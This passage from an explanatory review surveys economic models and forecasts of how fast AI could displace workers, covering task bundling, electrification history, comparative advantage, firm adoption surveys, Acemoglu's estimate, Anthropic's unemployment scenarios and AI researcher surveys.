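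How much protection this gives depends on whether extra time improves the work. The quality of the planner's work rises in proportion to the hours, without limit, which may be roughly true of preparing a legal strategy but is plainly false of answering a simple refund request. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of exposure overstate displacement when the tasks in a job depend on each other in this way. Freund and Mann (2026) use a different model in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*. The remaining tasks also become more important in their model, and they project that workers with moderate exposure to generative AI benefit on average.

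In the O-ring model, however, the last task need not require general AI. Imas gives the example of trucking, which employs about 3 million Americans as drivers. On long-haul routes, other people do the loading and logistics, so the driver's job is mostly driving. A system that can only drive could replace a long-haul driver, and trucking companies have a strong incentive to buy such a system. For jobs with few tasks, the bundle argument therefore supports the view that narrow AI is enough to replace workers.

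### The ability that many jobs might be waiting for

In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner popularized the phrase "drop-in remote worker" for a machine that could take on whole jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the announcement of a talk he gave that year, outlines the forecast behind it. The computing power used for AI was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were contributing a similar gain. "Unhobbling", or removing limits on what a model can do with its existing intelligence, would turn chatbots into agents. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. Another jump of that size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

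A firm that buys an ordinary AI tool has to rearrange its work around the tool, which accounts for much of the diffusion lag. A "drop-in" worker would need only what a new employee working from home needs, such as an email account, access to the files and some instructions. Firms that had never adopted earlier AI tools could therefore go straight to replacing staff. The comparison with school ages is little help in judging whether the machine could do this, though, because a sixteen-year-old who starts a job also gets better at it every week.

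Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thought models lacked this. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending more than a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had also started out imperfect, but they noticed what worked and improved, while a model lost whatever it had learned when the session ended. Patel compared writing better instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving notes for the next.

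Patel was responding to Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who had said that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on each white-collar task to automate those tasks within five years. Patel thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. He gave even odds that AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. He expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models after that, because copies working in different jobs could pool everything they learned.

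Other forecasters disagreed with Patel about when AI would learn as people do and whether this was the main obstacle. A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* replied that AI would speed up AI research, and put even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job was useful, but thought that other weaknesses, such as being poor agents or getting confused, held models back in most useful tasks. If Greenblatt is right, solving on-the-job learning would let AI take over fewer jobs at once than Patel expected.

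By December 2025, Patel himself expected more gradual change. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that AI companies were training models in advance to use particular software, such as Excel. Either models would soon learn such things for themselves, making this training pointless, or AGI was not imminent. He expected early versions of such learning within a year but thought that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He also did not expect runaway gains for whichever company made the first breakthrough. If he is right, the jobs that need the least learning would go first, and the losses would be spread over years rather than come in a single wave.

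In a recorded debate in March 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, also disagreed about how many abilities AI still lacks. Erdil's median estimate was that it would take 30 to 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row, while Barnett's was 10 to 15 years. Erdil thought an AI that could do any job that can be done remotely was about 30 years away. He had said 40 years in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion in which Ajeya Cotra said 13 and Daniel Kokotajlo said 4 for nearly the same milestone.

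Erdil and Barnett agreed that the economically important abilities are ones people hardly notice, such as common sense and adjusting a plan when something changes. Almost everyone has them, probably because evolution refined them over a very long time, which may also be why they are hard to build. Erdil described a puzzle in which a model has to find a password in one of sixteen numbered files. Opening a file costs a dollar, and if a file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. The password must therefore be in the last file, but models that were good at difficult mathematics opened files at random.

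Barnett thought that AI had gained its abilities in games, language and mathematics within a few years each, so perhaps only two or three abilities were left. Erdil replied that people had been saying this for a long time, and that each advance had exposed further weaknesses nobody had thought to mention. Barnett then suggested that AI might have had little economic effect so far because jobs need all of these abilities together, in which case the effect would be sudden once AI gained the last one. Erdil agreed that one could not simply extrapolate from past effects.

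This is the view in its purest form, and two people with very different timelines partly support it. But both also thought that an AI able to keep track of a long project would be very valuable by itself, and Erdil guessed that it could bring in trillions of dollars a year. Earning that much would probably involve replacing some workers before the list was complete. The evidence about agents has also gone out of date quickly. In early 2025 they got stuck on web pages and in video games, but the agents of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Tests on complete projects are a better guide to how much of a job agents still can't do.

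Erdil later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and in which Patel has invested. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), he and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu gave timelines of 2045 or later and expected the economy eventually to double every year or two. People who expect a long wait can therefore still expect very rapid change at the end of it.

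### Hanson's model of machines as partners and then rivals

Economists had modelled such a turning point long before these debates. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Robin Hanson sought to explain how machines could have raised wages for two centuries and still lower them later. He argued that jobs complement each other, so a computer that does one job well makes people in all the other jobs more productive, but it substitutes for people in the job it does.

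In the most relevant version of the model, people are better than computers at every type of job by a different factor. Computers first take the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, and as they get cheaper, the border moves towards jobs where it is larger. The people they displace move to the jobs beyond the border. At the border, hiring a person and buying a computer are equally good value, which fixes the wage:

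*human wage = human advantage in the border job × value of a computer's work*

Wages rise with output per person while computers do few jobs. Once computers do most jobs, the border between human and computer work can move only a little further, and if the human advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices.

Hanson gives an example of how fast the middle of this process could be. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows by 22% a year. Computers then go from doing 25% of job types to doing 75% in four years. In that time the value of a computer's work falls to a quarter of what it was and the human advantage at the border triples, so the equation implies that wages fall by about a quarter.

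The speed depends heavily on the assumed factor of three. If the human advantage at the 75th percentile were a hundred times that at the 25th, the same move would take about ten years at the same growth rate. Hanson did not estimate this spread from data, so the four-year figure is an illustration rather than a prediction.

Hanson points out that his model has no date on which machine intelligence arrives. Computers become better value each year, and when machines are cheap and jobs are similar, the transition is rapid even without a breakthrough. This supports the claim that displacement can be slow and then fast, but it weakens the link between the fast part and AGI. Hanson also leaves out new kinds of job, and he notes that wages could keep rising if people especially value services that only a human can provide.

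### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives the most detailed version of the view. Korinek and Suh define AGI as AI that can perform every task humans can, and they divide work into much smaller tasks than those in the O\*NET database. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, planning a lecture and reading the students' faces. Tasks differ in complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises steadily.

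Some work always remains for people if there is no limit to how complex tasks can be. If there is a limit, perhaps because the human brain has finite computing power, machines eventually pass it and automate all the work.

Wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to the growth of capital, meaning the machines, computers and buildings that do the automated work. Automation raises productivity, but it also leaves fewer tasks for people. If capital grows fast enough, those tasks become bottlenecks and the people who do them earn more. If automation outpaces capital, the remaining tasks can't usefully employ everyone. Some people then have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

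With *K* units of capital and *L* units of labour, wages reach their lowest level when the automated share of tasks reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*). Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 4.6 units of capital, one unit of labour and 61% of tasks already automated, numbers they chose so that workers receive 66% of income. If capital stayed at that level, wages would fall to their lowest level, about 36% of where they started, when machines could do 82% of tasks. With ten times as much capital, wages would not reach their lowest level until machines could do 98% of tasks.

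| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

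In the baseline AGI scenario, output grows by 18% a year after the collapse, but workers are worse off. Anyone who watched only wages in the early years would have little warning of the collapse.

The "bout of automation" scenario counts against the view that mass displacement requires general AI. Machines never learn all the tasks in that scenario, but wages still collapse because automation outpaces investment for several years. Wages also start to fall before machines learn the last task in the two AGI scenarios. In the model, a balance between automation and capital protects workers, and once AGI arrives, no amount of capital can restore that balance.

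The figures of 5 and 20 years come from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so these scenarios assume an AI timeline and cannot be evidence for one. They also do not forecast unemployment, because everyone in the model works at whatever wage the market offers. If demand for labour collapses, only pay falls. In a real economy with minimum wages and unemployment benefits, some people would probably lose their jobs as well.

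Later theory suggests that a collapse is not inevitable even near full automation. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), total labour income collapses only if the loss of human tasks outweighs the combined gains from machines making the remaining workers more productive and from improvements in the economy around them. Korinek and Suh themselves show that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people.

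### Early losses where demand is weak

The demand formula poses a problem for this view because, with an elasticity below 1, employment starts to fall with the first automated task and keeps falling. If demand does not respond to price at all, automating 30% of the work removes 30% of the jobs. For example, a company needs a certain number of payslips each month and will not order more when they get cheaper. Job losses in occupations like payroll do not require general AI, or even a machine that can do most of the job.

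Supporters can accept this and still deny that the losses add up to mass displacement. In Hanson's model, and in Korinek and Suh's, displaced people move to work that machines cannot yet do. When products get cheaper, customers also have more money to spend on other things. Garicano's example is the move out of American farming, which employed 40% of the workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2% now.

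The formula also illustrates this reply. Suppose 1,000 people work in two occupations of equal size, one with an elasticity of 0.5 and the other with 1.5, and free machines take over half the work in both. The first occupation loses 146 jobs and the second needs 207 more workers, so total demand for workers rises. Someone looking only at the national figures would see no displacement.

The 146 people may not get those jobs, because the second occupation may require a degree or be in another city. Both models leave this problem out by treating all workers as interchangeable. When Korinek and Suh drop that assumption in an extension of their model, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers can earn more and more while automation devalues the labour of the majority. The reply therefore holds best when automation is slow enough for people to retrain, or when the growing jobs are easy to enter.

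Strong bundles can even make things worse for the people at the bottom of an organisation. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that protecting a bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. In a law firm, for instance, a partner might use AI to review documents and stay just as busy, because clients still want the partner's judgement. The assistant who used to review those documents would have no work left, long before any machine could replace the partner.

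## The view that jobs will disappear slowly even after general AI arrives

People who expect jobs to disappear slowly think the pace depends more on how long it takes to put machines to use than on what the machines can do. Even if a machine could do both a law partner's job and an assistant's, the partner might keep working for years, because clients would have to trust the machine, a regulator would have to let it give legal advice, and somebody would have to take responsibility for its mistakes. People who hold this view can expect general AI very soon and still expect most people to be working decades later.

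Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, which some readers miss because of the word "normal". But they think its effects will take decades to arrive, as those of earlier technologies did.

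### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic change into four stages. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) illustrates them with software. Researchers first develop a capability, such as a language model that can write code. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a coding agent. Next, early adopters learn to use the product, and programmers who at first accepted whatever the agent wrote have since worked out more careful methods. The last stage is adaptation, in which organisations and laws change to suit the technology. Businesses might, for example, write most of their own programs instead of buying them from software companies. Narayanan thinks this stage takes decades and had not really started by July 2026, even in software.

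The first two stages can happen quickly because a few companies control them. The other two depend on millions of people changing their habits and on organisations agreeing to change together, which may never happen. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

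On this view, it hardly matters when AGI arrives. Narayanan agrees that AGI is already here in the sense that existing models could transform the economy without further improvement, once people had spent a couple of decades removing the obstacles. He and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Evidence against it would therefore have to come from firms reorganising their work much faster than they expect, not from test scores.

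They do not expect people to keep today's tasks. Narayanan predicted in an interview that AI will do any task someone can specify precisely, and that people will do the rest, including working out what to do next (quoted in Kling, 2026, *AI Links, 7/18/2026*).

### How factories adopted electricity

The main historical example behind this view is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. Owners arranged the work on several floors around the engine and put machines where the belts could reach them.

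Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Electricity then spread slowly. Only 3% of homes had electric light in 1899, according to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, which cites the economic historian Paul David. Electric motors supplied roughly 5% of factory power in 1900 and about half by 1920, according to You On AI Field Guide's *The Electric Motor Transition*.

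At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the belts. Productivity barely improved. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then build factories on a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one section without stopping the rest. American manufacturing productivity rose sharply in the 1920s, about forty years after the first generating stations. Narayanan compares the owners' first use of electric motors to the "drop-in" AI worker, and expects firms that simply replace an employee with an AI agent to be similarly disappointed.

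Cost, as well as the need to reorganise factories, delayed electrification. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* also points out that mains electricity became cheaper and more reliable, and that limits on immigration made American workers more expensive. *Gains from factory electrification* found that North Carolina manufacturers near hydropower plants were more likely to electrify between 1905 and 1926. If many owners waited because electricity was not worth the cost, their delay is a poor guide to how quickly firms will adopt a technology they can try for the price of a subscription.

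The case of electrification also has little to do with job loss, so it is better evidence about how long reorganisation can take than about what happens to workers afterwards. In North Carolina, electrification raised average wages, but it also raised the wage premium for skill and reduced workers' share of income.

### What slows firms down

Regulations often prohibit productive uses of AI, sometimes for good reasons. Even where a use is legal, the person who relies on AI may be liable for its errors. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute doctors' caution to malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices.

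Legislatures can repeal or add to such rules, so a forecast that relies on them is partly a forecast about politics. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction" because they want societies to keep people accountable for important decisions.

A firm needs to know when a machine will fail before it can redesign its work around it. Narayanan gives the example of an agent that is right 70% of the time. The firm can hand over seven kinds of request out of ten if the agent always succeeds at those seven, but someone has to check everything if the agent fails unpredictably on three requests out of ten. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

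AI may also speed up a part of the work that was not limiting output. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites research on 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased lines of code eightfold but software releases by only 30%. The developers still had to decide what to build, check it and take responsibility for it. A company would have to reorganise those steps too before its releases could grow nearly as much as its code.

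Dismissing people is expensive too, because the firm pays severance and loses their knowledge of the business. Many firms prefer to hire less instead. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, it takes nearly seven years to halve the workforce.

Some customers pay partly for a person's company or attention. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo doubts that this is an absolute barrier to automation. He imagines an AI therapist that is available at any hour, never tires and knows the patient perfectly, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. He also asks whether anyone would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. His examples are most persuasive where the customer wants a result, but someone who buys a ticket to hear a pianist play may be paying for the human presence itself.

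AGI in the purely cognitive sense could arrive without a machine that can do physical work such as mending a roof. Software can be copied to a million computers within a day of its release, but someone has to build, deliver and maintain each robot. Physical processes also limit the cognitive work that depends on them. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, however quickly a machine designs the drug.

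### Why people might keep work that machines do better

Even without these other obstacles, computing power could be the scarce resource. In an imaginary economy, one rack of computer chips can do $500 worth of drug research in an hour, or answer $40 worth of customer calls. A person can only answer calls, and gets through $20 worth in an hour. The rack is twice as productive at calls, but every hour it spends on them costs $500 in lost research, so the person keeps the job.

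Under what economists call comparative advantage, people do the work in which they are least far behind machines, because the machines' time is worth more on other work. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, relate this idea to the familiar comparison of people after AGI to ants. Even a vastly superior being might trade with ants if its time were limited.

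The protection lasts only while computing power is scarce enough. As firms install more racks, they run out of research worth $500 an hour. Once the best remaining use is worth less than $40, firms profit by using racks for the calls. An hour of the person's work then saves half an hour of computing, so the wage can't exceed the price of that half hour.

### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

Restrepo's model starts from this reasoning. He defines AGI as knowing how to use computing power to do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, which computers do by controlling machinery. He assumes computing power grows without limit.

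He separates work that an economy needs in order to keep growing, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, from work that it could grow without. He calls the first kind "bottleneck" work, whether or not machines can already do it. The second kind, he suggests, may include hospitality, crafts, customer support and academic economics. Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people doing any part of it would hold back the rest of the economy. They may leave some of the other work to people permanently.

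As in Korinek and Suh's model, workers who compete with machines eventually earn what it costs to have a machine do the same work. People in work that firms have not automated earn less than that, since otherwise firms would save money by replacing them. They may keep their jobs, but their pay stops rising with the economy. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo argues that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. He calls this only a possibility. If all work turned out to be essential, the model implies that machines would do some of every kind of work.

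Labour's share of national income approaches zero as machine computing grows. If reproducing all human work would take one unit of computing power, and the economy has one unit of machine computing, workers can receive at most half of all income. With nine units they can receive at most 10%, and with ninety-nine at most 1%. Their total wages need not fall, but nearly all the growth in income goes to the owners of the computers.

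Total wages in the model never fall below their level before AGI. Restrepo explains this by imagining a zone where people carry on without AGI. They could earn as much as before, so the wider economy has to offer workers at least that. The argument holds only if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If people in the zone also needed land or energy, they would have to outbid those who wanted it for machines. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, where wages collapse, capital makes workers more productive at first, but they lose this advantage when machines can use the capital without them. Even if total wages don't fall, an individual worker's pay, such as a translator's, could halve.

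The transition is gradual if computing power is scarce. Firms then automate the tasks that need the least of it first, workers move step by step to other tasks, and each occupation's wage changes smoothly, with temporary dips. If computing power is plentiful but methods for automating tasks are scarce, firms automate a task as soon as researchers find out how. Employment in that task drops at once, and the wage for a particular skill drops when the last task that uses it is automated.

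So Restrepo supports a slow transition only under the first condition. He cites estimates of about 10^21 operations a second for the world's computers and between 10^16 and 10^18 for a human brain, which suggest how scarce computing power could be. If replacing a worker took as much computing power as a whole brain, all those computers could replace at most 100,000 people. The capacity figure is a 2023 estimate, however, and assuming that a machine must match the brain to do the job comes close to the Susskinds' "AI fallacy". In his model, firms also automate as soon as it is profitable, so there is no diffusion lag. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for delay are independent of his.

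### Many fast changes that add up slowly

A slow national trend can hide rapid change in particular jobs. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) expects the overall change to take "years and probably decades". He expects a long, irregular series of transitions, some of them fast, with more disruption within occupations than movement between them. He is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent unemployment on the scale of 2009 to 2013, but he advises readers not to trust confident predictions about the labour market, including his own.

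Job losses could be gradual across an economy even if they were rapid within each occupation. If there were thirty occupations with a million workers each, and every year another one entered a two-year upheaval in which half its jobs disappeared, fifteen million jobs would be lost over about thirty years. That is roughly half a million a year, which would be hard to notice in the statistics of a large country. But a worker in one of the two occupations affected at any given time would have a 50% chance of losing their job during the two-year upheaval.

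### Whether general AI could speed up its own adoption

A general AI might be able to redesign a firm, as an electric motor could not redesign a factory. It could write the software that connects it to the order database, interview employees about unwritten rules, test itself on last year's cases and draft the documents a regulator wants. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor said so little about self-improving AI, which he considers crucial. They replied that improving the machine does not remove the important limits, because those lie outside it.

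Their reply is convincing for clinical trials and legislation but weaker for reorganising a firm, because much of that is office work, which a general AI could do by definition. New firms also have few old habits to change, and investors can buy old firms and rebuild them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention plans to do this with accounting firms and dental practices, though they warn that it may be hype. If the objection is right, workers would be displaced quickly after AGI in lightly regulated office work and slowly in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis could be wrong, and think this more likely if AI learns to improve itself. The blogger oliviahelens rejects their label in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, but thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035.

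AI has also spread faster than electricity did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41% of people in an American survey were using generative AI for work by November 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a capability to everyone overnight, but diffusion depends on how much people use it and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

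Figures for firms' AI use vary widely because they count different things. The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of firms about their AI use in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) gives the overall result, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks it down by firm size, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights it by employment. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census result with payment data from the finance company Ramp and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 36% of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.

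| What counts as using AI | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firm used it in any business function | Early October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| Same question, firms with 250 or more staff | Average of six surveys to early October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| Same question, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US business in Ramp's data paid for it that month | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
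| Executive reports that the firm uses it | Published February 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| McKinsey respondent reports regular use in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

The Census figure is the best guide to firms in general. It rose from 17.3% in November 2025, and at that pace half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029. Comparisons with earlier figures are unreliable because the Bureau broadened its question that month. The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, when an executive order required it to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

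None of these measures shows whether a firm has reorganised its work. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) describes a Census supplement in which 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months. Both surveys are consistent with the reply that AI is widely used but firms have not yet reorganised their work around it. They are less informative about agents, because an agent that works unattended overnight does not add to the hours executives spend using AI, and because both surveys predate the more capable agents of late 2026.

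Employers can also cut jobs before they have reorganised anything. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff reductions in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had done so because of AI they had put in place. They see this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about what AI can do. Even so, these jobs were lost years before the slow reorganisation that was supposed to set the pace of job loss.

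## How beliefs about AI timelines enter forecasts of job loss

An executive who cuts jobs in anticipation of AI is acting on a forecast of what machines will soon be able to do. Economists who predict job losses need such a forecast too. They often build it into a model as an assumption about the share of tasks that firms will automate in ten years, which few readers would recognise as an AI timeline.

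These assumptions vary widely. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over the next decade. These are forecasts of growth rather than jobs, but many of the models behind them start with an assumption about how much work machines will take over.

### Acemoglu's estimate of limited automation

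The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in 2024. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, which compares fourteen forecasts, lists its inputs. Acemoglu took 20% of tasks in the American economy to be exposed to AI, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. That comes to 4.6% of all tasks. Firms would save 27% of the labour cost of each automated task, or about 15% of its total cost. Multiplying the three numbers gives the gain in productivity:

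*0.20 × 0.23 × 0.154 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7% over ten years*

Acemoglu thought even this estimate might be too high because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, so he lowered it to 0.53% to allow for harder ones.

If firms automate only 4.6% of tasks in ten years, mass displacement in that time is very unlikely. But that conclusion is almost an assumption of the estimate. The 20% reflects what people thought language models could do in 2023. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, a narrow kind of AI that interprets images, where a firm often has to recover the cost of building a system from a single use. General-purpose models have since become far more capable, and one model can serve many uses. Acemoglu's result is therefore best read as a forecast of what happens if AI improves little.

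If automation moved faster and firms automated half of all tasks instead of 4.6%, the same formula would give a gain of 7.7% over ten years, still less than 1% a year. If they also saved 80% of the labour cost of each task instead of 27%, the gain would be about 23%. These figures are rough because the formula is reliable only for small changes. Two economists who agree on how much work machines will take over could therefore still differ threefold in the gain they predict. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with a different reading of the evidence and got a gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's.

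In 2023, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI would replace 7% of American workers and help 63%. They assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the tasks, and help workers in jobs where it could do between 10% and 49%. They expected the productivity gains to come over the ten years after businesses had widely adopted AI, so their forecast starts at adoption and does not require predicting when general AI will arrive.

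One of the higher forecasts comes from GATE, a model by researchers at Epoch AI in which growth in computing power drives automation. With its default settings, the world economy grows by 30% a year by 2035. Ege Erdil, the lead author, does not expect this, because his own timelines are longer. So even when a model includes a date for some change, its author may not expect the change to happen by then.

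### Anthropic's three scenarios

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the United States from 2026 to 2030 and vary the pace of AI. They work at the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. In their model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity but forces some workers to look for jobs in other occupations.

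The model's main inputs are what AI can do, how quickly firms adopt it, and whether it helps workers or replaces them. *Anthropic又发文* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese news report on the model, gives the example of a nurse. AI cannot wash a patient, but it can help the nurse write discharge instructions and can record vital signs by itself. It may also create new tasks, such as checking its decisions about which patients to treat first. Demand for nurses depends on the balance between these effects.

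Korinek and Suh's earlier model had no unemployment. In the new one, displaced workers need time to find other work, so the speed of displacement matters. Suppose AI eventually displaces 20% of workers and each takes six months to find another job. If this happens evenly over twenty years, 1% of workers lose their jobs each year, and about 0.5% are between jobs at any time. If the same 20% are displaced over four years, 5% lose their jobs each year and about 2.5% are between jobs at any time. With so many people searching at once, each might need a year instead, which would double the share between jobs to 5%.

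| | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI by 2030 | An economic effect like that of the internet | Can do half of knowledge work, mostly by itself | More productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge tasks |
| Adoption | Gradual | Incomplete | Rapid |
| Economic growth | Less than half a point higher | About twice the normal rate | About 15% a year |
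| Unemployment | 0.1 points higher | Within its historical range | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income | Falls least | Falls further | Falls from 60% to 45% |

In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 17.9% among people who started out in cognitive occupations, and the number of cognitive jobs falls by more than a fifth from its mid-2026 level. Yet workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, a result that Tabarrok (2026) stresses in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*. Labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45.2%, but the economy is 32.4% larger, so total wages equal 59.8% of what the economy's income would have been without AI (0.452 × 1.324 = 0.598). Total wages therefore do not show the job losses, because gains elsewhere offset what the displaced workers lose.

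In May 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Only the extreme scenario of the three from his company, Anthropic, reaches that range. That scenario usually requires self-improving AI, rapid adoption and almost no new knowledge tasks for people. A forecast like Amodei's therefore depends on more than powerful AI arriving early.

Several of these conditions change together from one scenario to the next, so the scenarios cannot show how much each contributes. On adoption, Korinek says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI has no economic impact if it "can do amazing things but nobody uses it". Anthropic's online tool *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers vary the assumptions about AI. Korinek and colleagues do not attach probabilities to the scenarios,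 so they are not predicting 11.9% unemployment. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), the scenarios also leave out political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres, and catastrophic risks from AI.

### Why one survey gave two dates 69 years apart

Forecasters who want a date for general AI often take it from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. In late 2023 the group surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but of full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2116.

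High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL) requires the same for every occupation. If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

One possible explanation is that researchers think of an occupation as more than its tasks. A surgeon has to combine many skills, respond to surprises and lead a team, and someone could imagine machines that do each part well arriving before one that does the whole job. This resembles the argument about strong bundles, but it can hardly justify a gap of 69 years, because coordinating the work is also a task.

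The rest of the gap probably comes from how the survey asked its questions. Before giving a date for FAOL, researchers estimated when machines would be able to replace particular workers, including truck drivers and surgeons, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This drew their attention to the hardest cases. The HLMI question instead included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, which rules out some reasons for delay. Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the dates.

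The answers are also unstable over time. In the previous year's survey, the dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL, respectively 13 and 48 years later than in this one. A forecast of job loss that relies on one of these dates could change by decades if its author chose the other question or the earlier survey.

AI researchers gave 2116 as a forecast of when machines could do all jobs, though some summaries report it as the date by which machines will have taken them. In both questions, the researchers were asked to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as a member of a jury has. Any diffusion lag would come after the dates they gave. Many occupations could also become automatable long before the last one does, so even a correct date for FAOL would not show when job losses begin.

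### Walsh's comparison of experts and non-experts

In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh surveyed about 300 experts in AI and robotics and about 550 non-experts, mostly readers of an online article about AI. He asked them about general AI, and also which of the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne had labelled by hand were at risk of automation within two decades.

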